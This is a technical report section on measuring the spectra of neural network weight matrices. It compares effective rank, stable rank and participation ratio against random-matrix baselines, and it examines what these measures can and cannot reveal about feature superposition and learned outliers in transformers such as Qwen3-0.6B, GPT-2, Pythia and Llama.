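The **99% energy count** is the smallest number of directions, taken in decreasing order of singular value, that hold at least 99% of the energy. For compression, this means the best approximation of that rank has a squared error of at most 1% of the energy. However, the count depends on an arbitrary threshold and is very sensitive to the tail of the spectrum.

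### One spectrum measured in six ways

Suppose a 100 × 100 matrix has one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1. Its energy is 100 + 99 = 199.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | nonzero singular values | 100 |
| 99% energy count | 100 + 98 × 1 = 198, just above 197.01 | 99 |
| Effective rank | shares 10/109 and 1/109; exp(4.48) | 88 |
| Same formula with σ² | shares 100/199 and 1/199; exp(2.98) | 19.7 |
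| Participation ratio | 199² / 10,099 | 3.9 |
| Stable rank | 199 / 100 | 1.99 |

All of these are correct. The strongest direction has half of the energy but only 9% of the sum of singular values, so the results depend on how heavily each formula weights it. Without that direction, the spectrum is flat and every measure gives 99. The energy threshold matters just as much, because one direction is enough for 50% of the energy, but 90% takes 81 directions and 99% takes 99.

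Features can easily produce spectra like this. The large shared vector that made feature directions nearly parallel without harming linear readout would bring the stable rank of their matrix close to 1, no matter how many features the matrix contains. Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) reject stable rank in *Spectral Weight Decay* because one large singular value can hide many active directions.

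The choice of measure also affects estimates of superposition. *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò, 2025) divides the number of features by the effective rank of the matrix of feature directions to get the number of features per dimension in use. With 200 features and the spectrum above, this index would be about 2.3, but it would be 51 if the participation ratio replaced the effective rank.

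### How the measures are related

Most of these measures belong to one family, which Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, use to compare them. Let q_i = σ_i²/Σσ_j² be the share of the energy in direction i. For any positive order α other than 1, define

R_α = (Σ q_i^α)^(1/(1−α)).

At α = 2 this is the participation ratio. As α approaches 1, it becomes the exponential of the entropy of the energy shares. As α approaches 0, every nonzero share counts equally and the result is the rank. As α grows without limit, only the largest share matters, and R_α approaches 1/q₁, which is the stable rank. Since R_α never increases with α, we get

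stable rank ≤ participation ratio ≤ entropy measure with σ² ≤ effective rank ≤ rank.

The effective rank fits into this order because squaring exaggerates differences between singular values, so the energy shares are always at least as uneven as the shares of σ. All five are equal when the nonzero singular values are equal. They can differ widely when the spectrum has a long tail, because entropy is more sensitive to the tail than the participation ratio is, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes.

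The 99% energy count has no fixed place in this order. It is above the effective rank in the example, but if the large singular value were 1,000 instead of 10, one direction would hold more than 99% of the energy, so the count would be 1 while the effective rank would be about 2.

### σ or σ²

Papers differ on which version of the entropy measure they call "effective rank". Roy and Vetterli used σ, as do Andriianov and colleagues, Pertl and colleagues, and *MLoRA* (2026). *BenchScope* (2026) normalises σ² but still credits the measure to Roy and Vetterli. In the example, the σ version gives 88 and the σ² version gives 20.

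Part of the confusion comes from covariance matrices. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) describes Roy and Vetterli's measure as normalising eigenvalues. For a covariance matrix, this agrees with the original definition because its eigenvalues are its singular values. These eigenvalues are also proportional to the squared singular values of the centred data, so applying the σ version to the covariance matrix gives the same result as applying the σ² version to the centred data.

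Both the σ and σ² versions of effective rank can be justified. Roy and Vetterli interpreted their measure using a theorem by Campbell about random vectors whose variances along the different directions are σ₁, σ₂ and so on. Multiplying together one coordinate from each of R independent vectors, each with M coordinates, gives M^R possible products. For large R, about (effective rank)^R terms are enough to describe these products with negligible error, so on average each vector contributes only as many significant dimensions as its effective rank. But a weight matrix whose inputs vary equally in all directions produces outputs with variances σ_i², and for those outputs the same theorem gives the σ² version. Roy and Vetterli also remarked that most of the properties they proved hold for other norms with minor modifications. A reported effective rank is hard to interpret if its author doesn't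 specify which version it is.

Papers also use other names inconsistently. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* uses "effective rank" for the 99% energy count. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026) computes "stable rank" as Σλ_i²/λ₁², where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix. If the 100 squared singular values in the example were such eigenvalues, this formula would give 1.01 instead of 1.99. Jha and Reagen call the participation ratio the "hard rank". In this report, "effective rank" always means the version that uses σ.

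### What a random matrix would give

A low value can easily look like evidence of learned structure when it isn't. The Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the spectrum of a large matrix with independent random entries, gives a baseline for each measure. With a rows and b columns, the stable rank of a random matrix is about

ab / (√a + √b)²,

and its participation ratio is about ab/(a + b). For a square matrix these are a quarter and a half of the width. A random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix therefore has a stable rank of about 256 and a participation ratio of about 512, although no direction in it is special. Its effective rank is about 824, and about 790 directions hold 99% of its energy.

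A random square matrix needs about 77% of its directions to hold 99% of its energy. *VeFA* (2025) reports that in three pretrained models (CLIP ViT-B/16, RoBERTa-base and GPT-2 Medium) roughly the top two-thirds of the directions hold more than 99%, and concludes that the spectra are concentrated. Most of this apparent concentration would be there without any training.

### Concentrated but not low-rank

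Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, shows how misleading a low stable rank can be. Fan (2026) analysed its attention matrices in an appendix to *Q-First*, a paper about running attention and feed-forward steps on separate hardware. The model's width is 1,024. Its query matrices are 2,048 × 1,024, and its key and value matrices are 1,024 × 1,024. Fan compared their stable ranks with those of a randomly initialised model and of a model with the same shape trained on only 372 million tokens.

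| Stable rank | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random initialisation | 350.7 | 258.9 | 257.6 |
| Trained on 372 million tokens | 43.3 | 29.5 | 55.9 |
| Official release | 47.6 | 44.1 | 145.5 |

The stable ranks of the random matrices agree well with the formula, which gives 351 for the query shape and 256 for the other two. Training reduces the stable rank of all three types, and that of the query matrices falls by a factor of about seven. The value matrices keep a much higher stable rank than the others only in the official release, so measurements of a briefly trained model would not show this gap.

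The model needs more than the 48 directions that a stable rank of 47.6 out of 1,024 might suggest. When Fan set all but the 48 largest singular values of the query and key matrices to zero, the model's prediction error rose by 1.92 bits per byte of text, more than twice the intact model's total error of about 0.90 in another of Fan's tests. Keeping 512 directions, half the width, still raised the error by 0.15. Cutting the value matrices to rank 48 raised it by 4.62.

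The query matrix's stable rank of 47.6 means that its strongest direction has 1/47.6, or about 2%, of the energy. Holding 99% of the energy therefore takes at least 48 directions, but the stable rank sets no upper limit below the full 1,024. Fan, who calls stable rank "a concentration statistic and not a rank", reports that the query and key matrices actually need 918. Random matrices would need about 950 for the query shape and about 790 for the key shape, so by this measure the trained matrices look much like random ones.

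Effective rank has done better as a guide to compression, but in specially trained models. Andriianov and colleagues trained Llama-style models with a penalty that subtracts roughly the same small amount from every singular value at each step, which pushes the smallest ones towards zero. In a model with 257 million parameters, cutting the matrices to their effective ranks preserved quality, while cutting further damaged it sharply. The penalty had already weakened the directions they removed, so the result may not carry over to ordinary models. Even in their own models, cutting the token embeddings and the output matrix to their effective ranks sharply degraded quality.

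### Near-full effective ranks in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model, seems at first to be the opposite case. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) examines the query, key, value and output matrices of each of the model's 144 attention heads separately. Each matrix is 768 × 64 or the transpose, so its rank can't exceed 64. All had a numerical rank of 64, although a few singular values were close to zero. The mean effective rank was also fairly close to 64 for each kind of matrix, but some heads had noticeably lower values, especially for their output matrices.

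Yamagiwa and colleagues measured the effective rank of single heads in GPT-2 small, whereas Fan measured the stable rank of matrices in Qwen3-0.6B that combine all the heads of a layer, so their results do not show that GPT-2 small uses its dimensions more fully. Much of the difference comes from the shapes of the matrices. A random 768 × 64 matrix is long and thin, so its columns are nearly perpendicular and its singular values nearly equal. Its effective rank is about 63, and its stable rank is about 38, or 60% of the maximum, compared with 25% for a random square matrix. An untrained head would therefore have an effective rank near 64, so the heads that fall well below that are more informative.

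### Reporting a measurement

A useful report names the measure and gives its formula, including whether it uses σ or σ². It also gives the matrix's shape and the measure's value for a random matrix of that shape, so that readers can see how much training changed it. Fan's table does this. Without its first row, the 145.5 for the value matrices would look like a drastic collapse rather than a drop of a little less than half.

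The report should also specify how the weights were prepared. Transformers rescale each coordinate of the activation vector before a layer reads it. Multiplying these scaling factors into the layer's weight matrices preserves the model's output but generally changes the matrices' singular values. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that older versions of TransformerLens, a popular library for studying models, did this by default when loading a model. When they applied such preprocessing to GPT-2 small, only 16 of the 60 strongest connections between heads stayed the same, as measured by a score that depends on singular values.

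Finally, values of different measures shouldn't be compared, even to see a trend. Jha and Reagen trained GPT-2-style models with feed-forward steps of different widths and measured the spectra of the neuron activations. With the common optimiser AdamW, doubling the width raised the entropy measure (with σ²) by about 58% but the participation ratio by only about 22%. The models seem to have used much of the added width by the first measure but little of it by the second.

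## Does a spectrum show how many features share those dimensions?

A spectrum alone doesn't determine how many features share a layer's dimensions. Two sets of feature directions can have the same singular values even if one set is twice as large as the other, or if only one has any interference. If we also know the lengths of the directions, the spectrum determines the total overlap, but not which features overlap.

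Here W is the matrix of feature directions. Researchers know W in the toy model but have to estimate it for a trained transformer, so these results describe the best case.

### Different features, same spectrum

The squared singular values of W are the nonzero eigenvalues of its frame operator WWᵀ. Suppose we multiply W on the right by an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects the N-dimensional space of feature values. Because QQᵀ is the identity,

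(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ.

The frame operator, the singular values and the output singular vectors stay the same. But each column of WQ is a mixture of the old columns, so the new columns can have different lengths and angles between them. Some can be zero, which leaves fewer features.

For example, five unit vectors pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon have a frame operator of 2.5 times the 2 × 2 identity matrix. Two perpendicular vectors of length √2.5 ≈ 1.58 have the same frame operator. Five features sharing two dimensions can therefore have the same spectrum as two features with a dimension each. The rank, effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank all equal 2 in both cases.

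Uneven spectra are just as ambiguous. Consider again the spectrum with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1. It could belong to 100 perpendicular features, one of which has a direction ten times as long as the others, and then there is no interference at all. It could also belong to 199 features with directions of length one. To build these, take 100 perpendicular unit vectors e₀, e₁, …, e₉₉. One feature has direction e₀, and each of the other 99 vectors provides two features, with directions

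(e₀ + e_k)/√2 and (e₀ − e_k)/√2.

The squared coordinates along e₀ sum to 1 + 198 × ½ = 100, those along each e_k sum to 1, and the cross terms cancel. If feature values are never negative and the two features of a pair are never active together, a nonlinear decoder can recover all 199 features exactly. The features are in superposition, with almost two per dimension, yet their effective rank of 88 and participation ratio of 3.9 are the same as for the 100 perpendicular features.

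A layer with no superposition can therefore have a high or a low effective rank, so a high value doesn't show that a layer holds many features in superposition, nor does a low value show that its features are crowded together. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that effective rank and participation ratio estimate the number of significant dimensions but don't directly measure the number of features per neuron. Both measures are at most the width m, but the number of features can exceed it.

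### What the spectrum fixes when the lengths are known

Suppose every feature direction has length one. The squared singular values λ_a then add up to N, so the spectrum does give the number of features. It also gives their total overlap. The proof of the total-overlap bound used the equation

Σ_a λ_a² = N + Σ_{i≠j} ⟨w_i, w_j⟩².

The participation ratio is PR = (Σλ_a)²/Σλ_a², which here equals N²/Σλ_a². Substituting this gives

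Σ_{i≠j} ⟨w_i, w_j⟩² = N²/PR − N.

For the pentagon, the total is 25/2 − 5 = 7.5. A flat spectrum has the largest possible participation ratio, m, which gives the minimum overlap, N(N − m)/m.

Dividing by N shows that each feature's squared overlaps with the others add up to N/PR − 1 on average. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this average rises from the earlier figure of 243 to 487 if the participation ratio is only 2,048. So a lower participation ratio means more interference, provided that the number of features is fixed and their directions have length one. The stable rank and the effective rank give only limits on this average. Since the participation ratio lies between them, using the effective rank in its place gives a lower limit, and using the stable rank gives an upper limit.

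If the lengths differ, the same steps lead to

Σ_{i≠j} ⟨w_i, w_j⟩² = (Σ‖w_i‖²)²/PR − Σ‖w_i‖⁴.

The spectrum fixes the first term but not the second. The first term is 12.5 for both the pentagon and the two longer vectors. The second is 5 for the pentagon and 2 × 2.5² = 12.5 for the two vectors. Subtracting the second term from the first gives a total overlap of 7.5 for the pentagon and 0 for the two vectors.

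Some measures of superposition rely on the feature vectors' lengths being close to one. For toy models with equally important features, Elhage and colleagues estimated the number of dimensions per feature by dividing m by the sum of the squared entries of W, which equals Σσ². *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) measures superposition with the inverse, Σσ²/m. This correctly gives 2.5 features per dimension for the pentagon, but it also gives 2.5 for the two perpendicular vectors, where the right answer is 1. The measure is reasonable in the toy model because accurate reconstruction pushes the length of each represented feature towards one, but Bereska and colleagues point out that multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the measure's value. If two training methods produce weights of different sizes, the measure can differ between them even if the features overlap equally.

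Knowing the lengths still doesn't reveal the arrangement. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, compare eight unit vectors pointing to the corners of a cube with eight pointing to the corners of a square antiprism, which is a cube with its top face turned by 45 degrees. Both have a flat spectrum and a total squared overlap of 13.3. In the cube, every feature has an exact opposite, with an inner product of −1, while the strongest overlap in the antiprism is about −0.80. Elhage and colleagues found the antiprism in their trained toy models.

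### Feature capacity

Researchers need a separate number for each feature to describe how the overlap is distributed. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / Σ_j ⟨w_i, w_j⟩²,

where the sum includes j = i. The capacity is 1 if the feature is perpendicular to all others, and it approaches 0 as the overlaps grow. It is the same quantity that Elhage and colleagues called feature dimensionality, as Shi and colleagues show. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, C_i is the share of the variance in a readout along w_i that comes from feature i itself. Each feature in the pentagon has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5, and each of the two perpendicular features has a capacity of 1.

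Scherlis and colleagues proved that the capacities add up to at most the rank of W. Ivanov and colleagues give a shorter proof that compares each feature's capacity with its leverage. The leverage of feature i is ℓ_i = w_iᵀF⁺w_i, where F = WWᵀ is the frame operator and F⁺ is its pseudoinverse. F⁺ inverts F on the span of the feature directions and is zero on the orthogonal complement.

1. The leverages add up to the trace of F⁺F. This matrix is the projection onto the space spanned by the feature directions, so its trace is the rank of W.
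2. The denominator of C_i equals w_iᵀFw_i. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to the vectors F^½w_i and (F⁺)^½w_i, gives ‖w_i‖⁴ ≤ (w_iᵀFw_i)(w_iᵀF⁺w_i).
3. Dividing by w_iᵀFw_i gives C_i ≤ ℓ_i, and adding this up over all features gives ΣC_i ≤ rank.

There is also a lower limit. The squared lengths ‖w_i‖² add up to Σλ_a, and the denominators w_iᵀFw_i add up to Σλ_a². Another use of Cauchy–Schwarz then shows that ΣC_i is at least (Σλ_a)²/Σλ_a², so

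PR ≤ ΣC_i ≤ rank.

The spectrum therefore sets upper and lower bounds on the total capacity, but it reveals little about how the features divide it. If the spectrum is flat, the total must be m. Scherlis and colleagues prove that for any N capacities between 0 and 1 that add up to m, some matrix with a flat spectrum has exactly those capacities. For example, a flat spectrum in 4,096 dimensions could belong to 4,096 features with a capacity of 1 each or to a million features with about 0.004 each.

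Training can lead to either kind of solution. Scherlis and colleagues studied a small network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared feature values, using neurons that square their inputs. The best solution depends on the features' kurtosis. For features with mean zero, this is the average fourth power divided by the squared variance. Kurtosis rises as features become rarer. If a feature is present with probability p and, when present, takes values spread evenly over an interval centered on zero, its kurtosis is 1.8/p.

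With six equally important features of this kind and three neurons, the best network when p is above 0.6, where the kurtosis is below 3, gives three features a dimension each and does not represent the rest. When p is below 0.6, the best network represents all six, each with a capacity of ½. The three singular values are equal in both networks, so every effective-rank measure equals 3, even though one network represents twice as many features as the other.

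### How each feature spreads over the spectrum

Ivanov and colleagues add information about individual features to the spectrum. For each distinct nonzero eigenvalue λ_e of the frame operator, let P_e be the projection onto its eigenspace, the set of directions that F stretches by the factor λ_e. The share of feature i in that eigenspace is

p_{i,e} = ‖P_e w_i‖² / ‖w_i‖².

The shares of a feature add up to 1. Together with the eigenvalues, they form the feature's spectral measure. If E_i denotes an average weighted by these shares, then

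C_i = ‖w_i‖² / E_i[λ] and ℓ_i = ‖w_i‖² E_i[1/λ].

A feature's capacity equals its leverage only if the feature lies entirely in one eigenspace. When the capacities add up to the full rank, every feature must meet this condition. The features then split into groups that occupy perpendicular subspaces, so features in different groups don't interfere. Each group forms a tight frame within its own subspace.

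Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with five unit-length features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form an equilateral triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the perpendicular axis. The eigenvalues of the frame operator are 3/2 and 3/2 in the plane of the triangle, and 2 along the axis. Each triangle feature has an inner product of −½ with each of the other two, so its capacity is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3. Each feature in the opposed pair has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The capacities add up to 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3, which is the rank.

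Five unit vectors can have these eigenvalues without forming separate groups. For example, they can lie on a cone around the axis, each with height √0.4, with their horizontal parts forming a regular pentagon of radius √0.6. The frame operator is the same and the total squared overlap is still 3.5, but now every feature overlaps with all four others. Each feature has 60% of its squared length in the plane and 40% along the axis, so its average eigenvalue is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.7 and its capacity is about 0.59. The capacities add up to only 2.94. The spectral measures distinguish the cone from the triangle and opposed pair, even though both arrangements have the same spectrum.

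| Feature directions | Features | Squared singular values | Total squared overlap | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular pentagon | 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| Two perpendicular vectors of length 1.58 | 2 | 2.5, 2.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Triangle and opposed pair | 5 | 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 3.5 | 0.67 (triangle), 0.5 (pair) |
| Cone of five vectors | 5 | 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 3.5 | 0.59 |
| Corners of a cube | 8 | 2.67, 2.67, 2.67 | 13.3 | 0.375 |
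| Corners of a square antiprism | 8 | 2.67, 2.67, 2.67 | 13.3 | 0.375 |

Ivanov and colleagues prefer the frame operator to the Gram matrix because reordering the features rearranges the Gram matrix but leaves the frame operator unchanged. Reordering is a special case of multiplying W by an orthogonal matrix, so the frame operator doesn't depend on the order of the features for the same reason that it doesn't depend on how many there are. Computing the spectral measures requires the feature directions as well as the frame operator.

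Ivanov and colleagues then tested whether trained toy models use all their available capacity. They trained 3,200 models on 1,024 equally important features, with 32 widths from 16 to 512, 50 levels of sparsity from 0 to 99%, and two runs for each combination. Across the runs, the features' capacities added up to nearly m. The total fell slightly short at high sparsity, where some features were also spread over more eigenspaces.

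This is weaker evidence of learned structure than it seems, because random directions would also come close to the maximum in the narrower models. Random unit vectors have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so their capacities add up to about N/(N + m) of the maximum. With 1,024 features, that is 98% at width 16, 80% at width 256 and 67% at width 512. A total near m is clearly a result of training only in the wider models. Even there, it needn't involve superposition, because a model that gives m features a dimension each and ignores the others also has a total capacity of exactly m.

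Ivanov and colleagues also note that they verified full use of capacity only in toy models, and that nobody has directly measured whether real models' features lie in single eigenspaces.

### Features per effective dimension

Pertl and colleagues' index is the number of features divided by the effective rank, and only the effective rank comes from the spectrum. They designed the index for graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules by passing information between linked nodes. To count features, they start from a list of known concepts and count those that the network has learned. In some experiments, they train a linear probe for each concept and count the concept if the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one at least 60% of the time. The index therefore omits any feature that is not on the list.

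The index also doesn't reflect how the directions are arranged. Pertl and colleagues note that six directions in a plane can have an effective rank of about 2 whether they form a hexagon or clusters. So they added a second index, which compares the average squared overlap with the Welch minimum and with the value for random directions.

However, the second index can miss the same difference, because the average squared overlap of unit vectors depends only on their number and participation ratio. Three copies each of two perpendicular vectors have a total squared overlap of 36/2 − 6 = 12, the same as a regular hexagon. Both arrangements score 3 on the first index and perfectly on the second, although no decoder can distinguish the copies.

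The first index is more useful when the list of features is fixed. In one experiment, networks with 16 dimensions had to detect rings of three, four, five and six nodes. Each ring size could have had its own dimension, but the index was still above 1. In 41% to 88% of the trained networks, depending on the architecture, the probe directions for at least two ring sizes had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.9. A low effective rank does indicate overlap here, because the number of directions is known and they all have length one. It doesn't indicate a shortage of dimensions, since the networks had four times as many as they needed.

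Bereska and colleagues apply the entropy formula to the activations of a sparse autoencoder instead of the spectrum. They calculate each learned feature's share of the total activation over many inputs, take the exponential of the entropy of these shares to get a feature count, and divide that count by the number of neurons. Unlike an effective rank, the count can exceed the layer's width. In toy models, where the right answer is known, their measure correlated with it at 0.94.

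In other networks, the result depends on how well the autoencoder finds the features. Rare features add very little to the count. If one feature has 99% of the total activation and nine others share the remaining 1%, the formula gives a count of about 1.08 instead of ten.

### Why near-minimal overlap is weak evidence

When N is much larger than m, the total squared overlap between random unit vectors is close to the minimum possible. It is about (N − 1)/(N − m) times the minimum, or 1.004 times for a million features in 4,096 dimensions.

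Borobia and colleagues measured a similar closeness under the best linear readouts and trace it to leverage. If the readout gives feature i a weight of 1, the squared weights it gives to all other features add up to at least 1/ℓ_i − 1, where ℓ_i is the leverage of feature i. Since the leverages add up to m (when W has full rank), the total over all features is smallest when every leverage equals m/N. Distance from the minimum therefore measures only how uneven the leverages are, and random directions come close to the minimum because their leverages are nearly equal.

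The same formula confirms a guess by Scherlis and colleagues, who proposed leverage as an alternative definition of capacity. They suspected, without checking the algebra, that leverage corresponds to reading each feature with the best linear readout instead of along the feature's own direction. For uncorrelated features with variance 1, the best readout has a total variance of 1/ℓ_i, of which 1 comes from the feature itself, so the feature's share is ℓ_i.

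The spectrum doesn't determine how leverage is distributed across features. In the decomposition W = UΣVᵀ, restricted to the nonzero singular values, ℓ_i is the sum of the squared entries in row i of V, because the singular values cancel out. The triangle and opposed pair together have the same spectrum as the cone, but each feature has a leverage of 2/3 in the triangle, 1/2 in the pair, and 3/5 in the cone. Only the cone reaches the minimum for the best linear readouts.

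A large distance from the minimum is more informative than a small one. All 40 released matrices had more cross-talk than random directions. The standard deviation of their leverages was 9% to 47% of the mean, compared with 0.5% to 2% for the random directions. To test whether fitting a sparse autoencoder causes this unevenness, Borobia and colleagues used two sets of autoencoders trained in the same way, one on the language model SmolLM2-135M and the other on a randomly initialised copy. The autoencoders for the random copy had only 1.0038 to 1.0065 times the minimum cross-talk, and those for the trained model had more at all ten layers. The extra unevenness therefore seems to come from what the model learned, but this evidence comes from a single pair of models.

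The ratio still doesn't show how many features share each dimension. For one layer of Pythia-160m, Borobia and colleagues compared autoencoders with 5.3, 42.7 and 85.3 directions per dimension. The number of directions rose sixteenfold, but the ratio barely changed, at 1.067, 1.075 and 1.073.

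## What do the spectra of trained transformers look like?

A weight matrix starts training filled with independent random numbers, and large matrices of this kind have a predictable spectrum. Researchers use that spectrum as a baseline and look for singular values outside it. In trained transformers, the query, key and value matrices usually have some singular values far above the random range, while attention output matrices often have none. But weight decay, optimiser choice and training length also change spectra, so a difference between two models' spectra need not reflect a difference in their features.

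### The spectrum of a random matrix

Suppose a p × q matrix has independent entries with mean zero and standard deviation s. The Marchenko–Pastur law states that, as the matrix grows with p/q fixed, its singular values fill the range between a lower edge σ₋ and an upper edge σ₊:

σ₋ = s|√p − √q| and σ₊ = s(√p + √q).

Within this range, the density of singular values at σ is proportional to

√((σ₊² − σ²)(σ² − σ₋²)) / σ.

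The entries needn't follow a normal distribution, as long as very large ones are rare enough.

The stable rank of a random matrix follows from the upper edge. The energy is the sum of the squared entries, which is about pqs². The largest squared singular value is about s²(√p + √q)². Dividing the first by the second cancels s² and gives the baseline already used for Qwen3-0.6B:

pq / (√p + √q)².

The lower end of the spectrum depends strongly on the matrix's shape. The singular values of a random square matrix extend down to zero and are densest there. A random matrix with the shape of Llama 3.1 8B's key matrix, 1,024 × 4,096, has singular values between 32s and 96s and none near zero. A non-square matrix can therefore have outliers at both ends of its spectrum, but a square one can have them only at the upper end.

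A matrix can agree with the law and still contain features. For example, the law describes a matrix made of the coin-toss feature directions, whose coordinates are all +1/√m or −1/√m. A million of these directions in 4,096 dimensions have singular values between about 14.6 and 16.6, with no outliers.

### When a learned direction produces an outlier

A common model of a trained matrix is a sum of two parts, a learned signal with few directions and random noise. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, use a theorem by Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi to work out when the signal becomes visible. A signal direction with singular value θ produces an outlier only if

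θ > s(pq)^¼.

For an n × n matrix, this threshold is s√n, half of the upper edge. If t = θ/(s√n) is the signal strength relative to the threshold, then for t > 1 the theorem puts the outlier at s√n(t + 1/t) and the squared cosine between its singular vector and the true signal direction at 1 − 1/t². At t = 1.2, the outlier is less than 2% above the edge and the squared cosine is only 0.31, so most of the singular vector is noise. At t = 3, the outlier is 67% above the edge and the squared cosine is 0.89. The theorem describes very large matrices, but in simulations with 100 × 200 matrices, Nishikawa and colleagues measured a squared cosine of 0.940, close to the predicted 0.939.

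A signal direction below the threshold produces no outlier. In a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, a learned direction can have as much energy as the average noise direction, about 0.1% of the total, without appearing as an outlier. The number of outliers is therefore at best a lower bound on the number of learned directions, and each learned direction may mix many features. The theorem also assumes that the signal has few directions. If training changes hundreds of directions a little, the whole spectrum changes shape but may not produce any outliers.

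Some outliers have nothing to do with features. Adding a constant c to every entry of a p × q matrix adds a rank-one signal with singular value c√(pq). For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this passes the threshold once c exceeds s/64, so shifting the mean by 2% of the standard deviation is enough to produce an outlier. Shuffling the entries helps identify such outliers because it destroys any pattern in the entries' arrangement but keeps their values. An outlier that remains after shuffling must come from the values alone.

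Outlier counts also depend on the estimate of s. If s is calculated from all the entries, the signal inflates it and raises the edge. *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) avoids most of this inflation by matching the median of the spectrum to the median of the law. Nishikawa and colleagues compared two other fitting methods on a small image classifier. In the first layer, one method found 226 outliers among 1,024 singular values, and the other found 260. They also raised the edge slightly to allow for fluctuations in the largest singular value of a finite random matrix. For a matrix of width 1,024, this correction is well under 1%, so the estimate of s matters far more.

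### Which matrices depart from the law

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared the law with the spectra of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over all layers, the query matrices in all three models had larger outliers and departed further from the law than the attention output matrices. The table gives the paper's results for one layer, block 10.

| Matrix | Outliers in Pythia-410M | Outliers in Llama 3.1 8B |
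|---|---|---|
| Query | above the upper edge | above the upper edge |
| Key, value | above the upper edge | at both ends |
| Attention output | no significant ones | no significant ones |
| Gate | (Pythia has no gate matrix) | at both ends |
| Up | at both ends | at both ends |
| Down | at both ends | no small ones |

The matrices' shapes explain part of this pattern. Pythia's key and value matrices are square, so they can't have outliers at the lower end, whereas Llama's have four times as many columns as rows. An up matrix has more rows than columns, so at the start of training it passes on every input direction with considerable strength. A singular value below the lower edge means that training has made the matrix suppress that direction. This is as much a learned change as a large outlier, but every effective-rank measure gives such a direction less weight than one that training hasn't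 changed.

To see whether the outliers had anything to do with the data, Staats and colleagues ran text through the models and computed the covariance matrix of the activations entering each weight matrix. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the activations vary independently, in the sense of being uncorrelated. For each input singular vector v_k of the weight matrix, they took the largest inner product with any eigenvector f_j:

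O_k = max_j ⟨v_k, f_j⟩.

In BERT's up matrix, this overlap exceeded 0.5 for outliers at both ends of the spectrum and was much lower in between. A random direction in BERT's 768 dimensions would have an overlap of only about 0.12. A few large outliers in Llama's query matrix also had high overlap. The attention output matrices in block 10 of Pythia and Llama showed no notable overlap.

The match between outliers and overlap is good evidence that the outliers come from learning. It is weaker evidence about features. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of terms that each contain an input activation vector, so training adds weight mostly along directions in which the activations are large, whatever those directions represent. The eigenvectors are perpendicular by construction, so they can't all match overlapping feature directions. Because O_k takes the best match among all eigenvectors,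 a high value could also come from a direction in which the activations hardly vary.

### How the pattern develops during training

Pythia has public checkpoints from throughout its 143,000 training steps. After 1,000 steps, the singular vectors with the largest singular values in every type of matrix in block 10 already overlapped with the activation directions. This overlap then grew considerably for the query, key and value matrices but mostly disappeared for the attention output matrix. In the up and down matrices, the singular vectors with the smallest singular values began to overlap with the activation directions only late in training.

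The outliers also vary with depth. In block 20, the value matrix developed its strong outliers between steps 50,000 and 143,000. Block 2 ended up with fewer and smaller outliers, which Staats and colleagues attribute to weaker gradients in early layers. The pattern for attention output also had exceptions. In block 15 of Pythia, the largest singular values of that matrix did overlap with the activations.

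Staats and colleagues conclude that attention output matrices stay close to their random initial state. This is doubtful, at least for Pythia, because the overlap in block 10 appeared and later declined across checkpoints, so the matrix must have changed. Their overlap test also covers only the input side of each matrix, so it could miss large learned changes in where an attention output matrix writes in the activation vector.

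Another of their experiments directly shows that a network can learn while its spectra barely change. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten classes, and multiplied the inputs to its final step by 15 so that tiny changes in the weights had large effects on the output. The weights stayed very close to their initial values, but the network still classified 44% of the test images correctly, compared with 53% for the ordinary version and 10% for guessing.

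### Counting outliers in attention matrices

Larger surveys have to automate the choice of edge, and a small error in the rule can produce most of the result. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) counted outliers in 11 pretrained transformers. In Llama 2 7B, the query matrices averaged 1,519 outliers per layer out of 4,096 singular values, and the value matrices averaged 1,392. Across all the square matrices they measured, 33% to 39% of the singular values counted as outliers.

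A random matrix would give nearly the same result. Dewage and colleagues estimate the noise variance by dividing the median squared singular value by 1 + γ, where γ is the matrix's longer side divided by its shorter one. For a random square matrix, the median squared singular value is only about 0.65 times the mean, and the rule then halves it. With the usual formula, the estimated upper edge is 57% of the true one, so the rule counts about 31% of a purely random matrix's singular values as outliers, or about 1,290 of 4,096. Llama 2's query matrices have roughly 230 more outliers than that, and its value matrices roughly 100 more. The query matrices still rank first, as in the results of Staats and colleagues, but their excess over a random matrix is far smaller than their raw outlier count.

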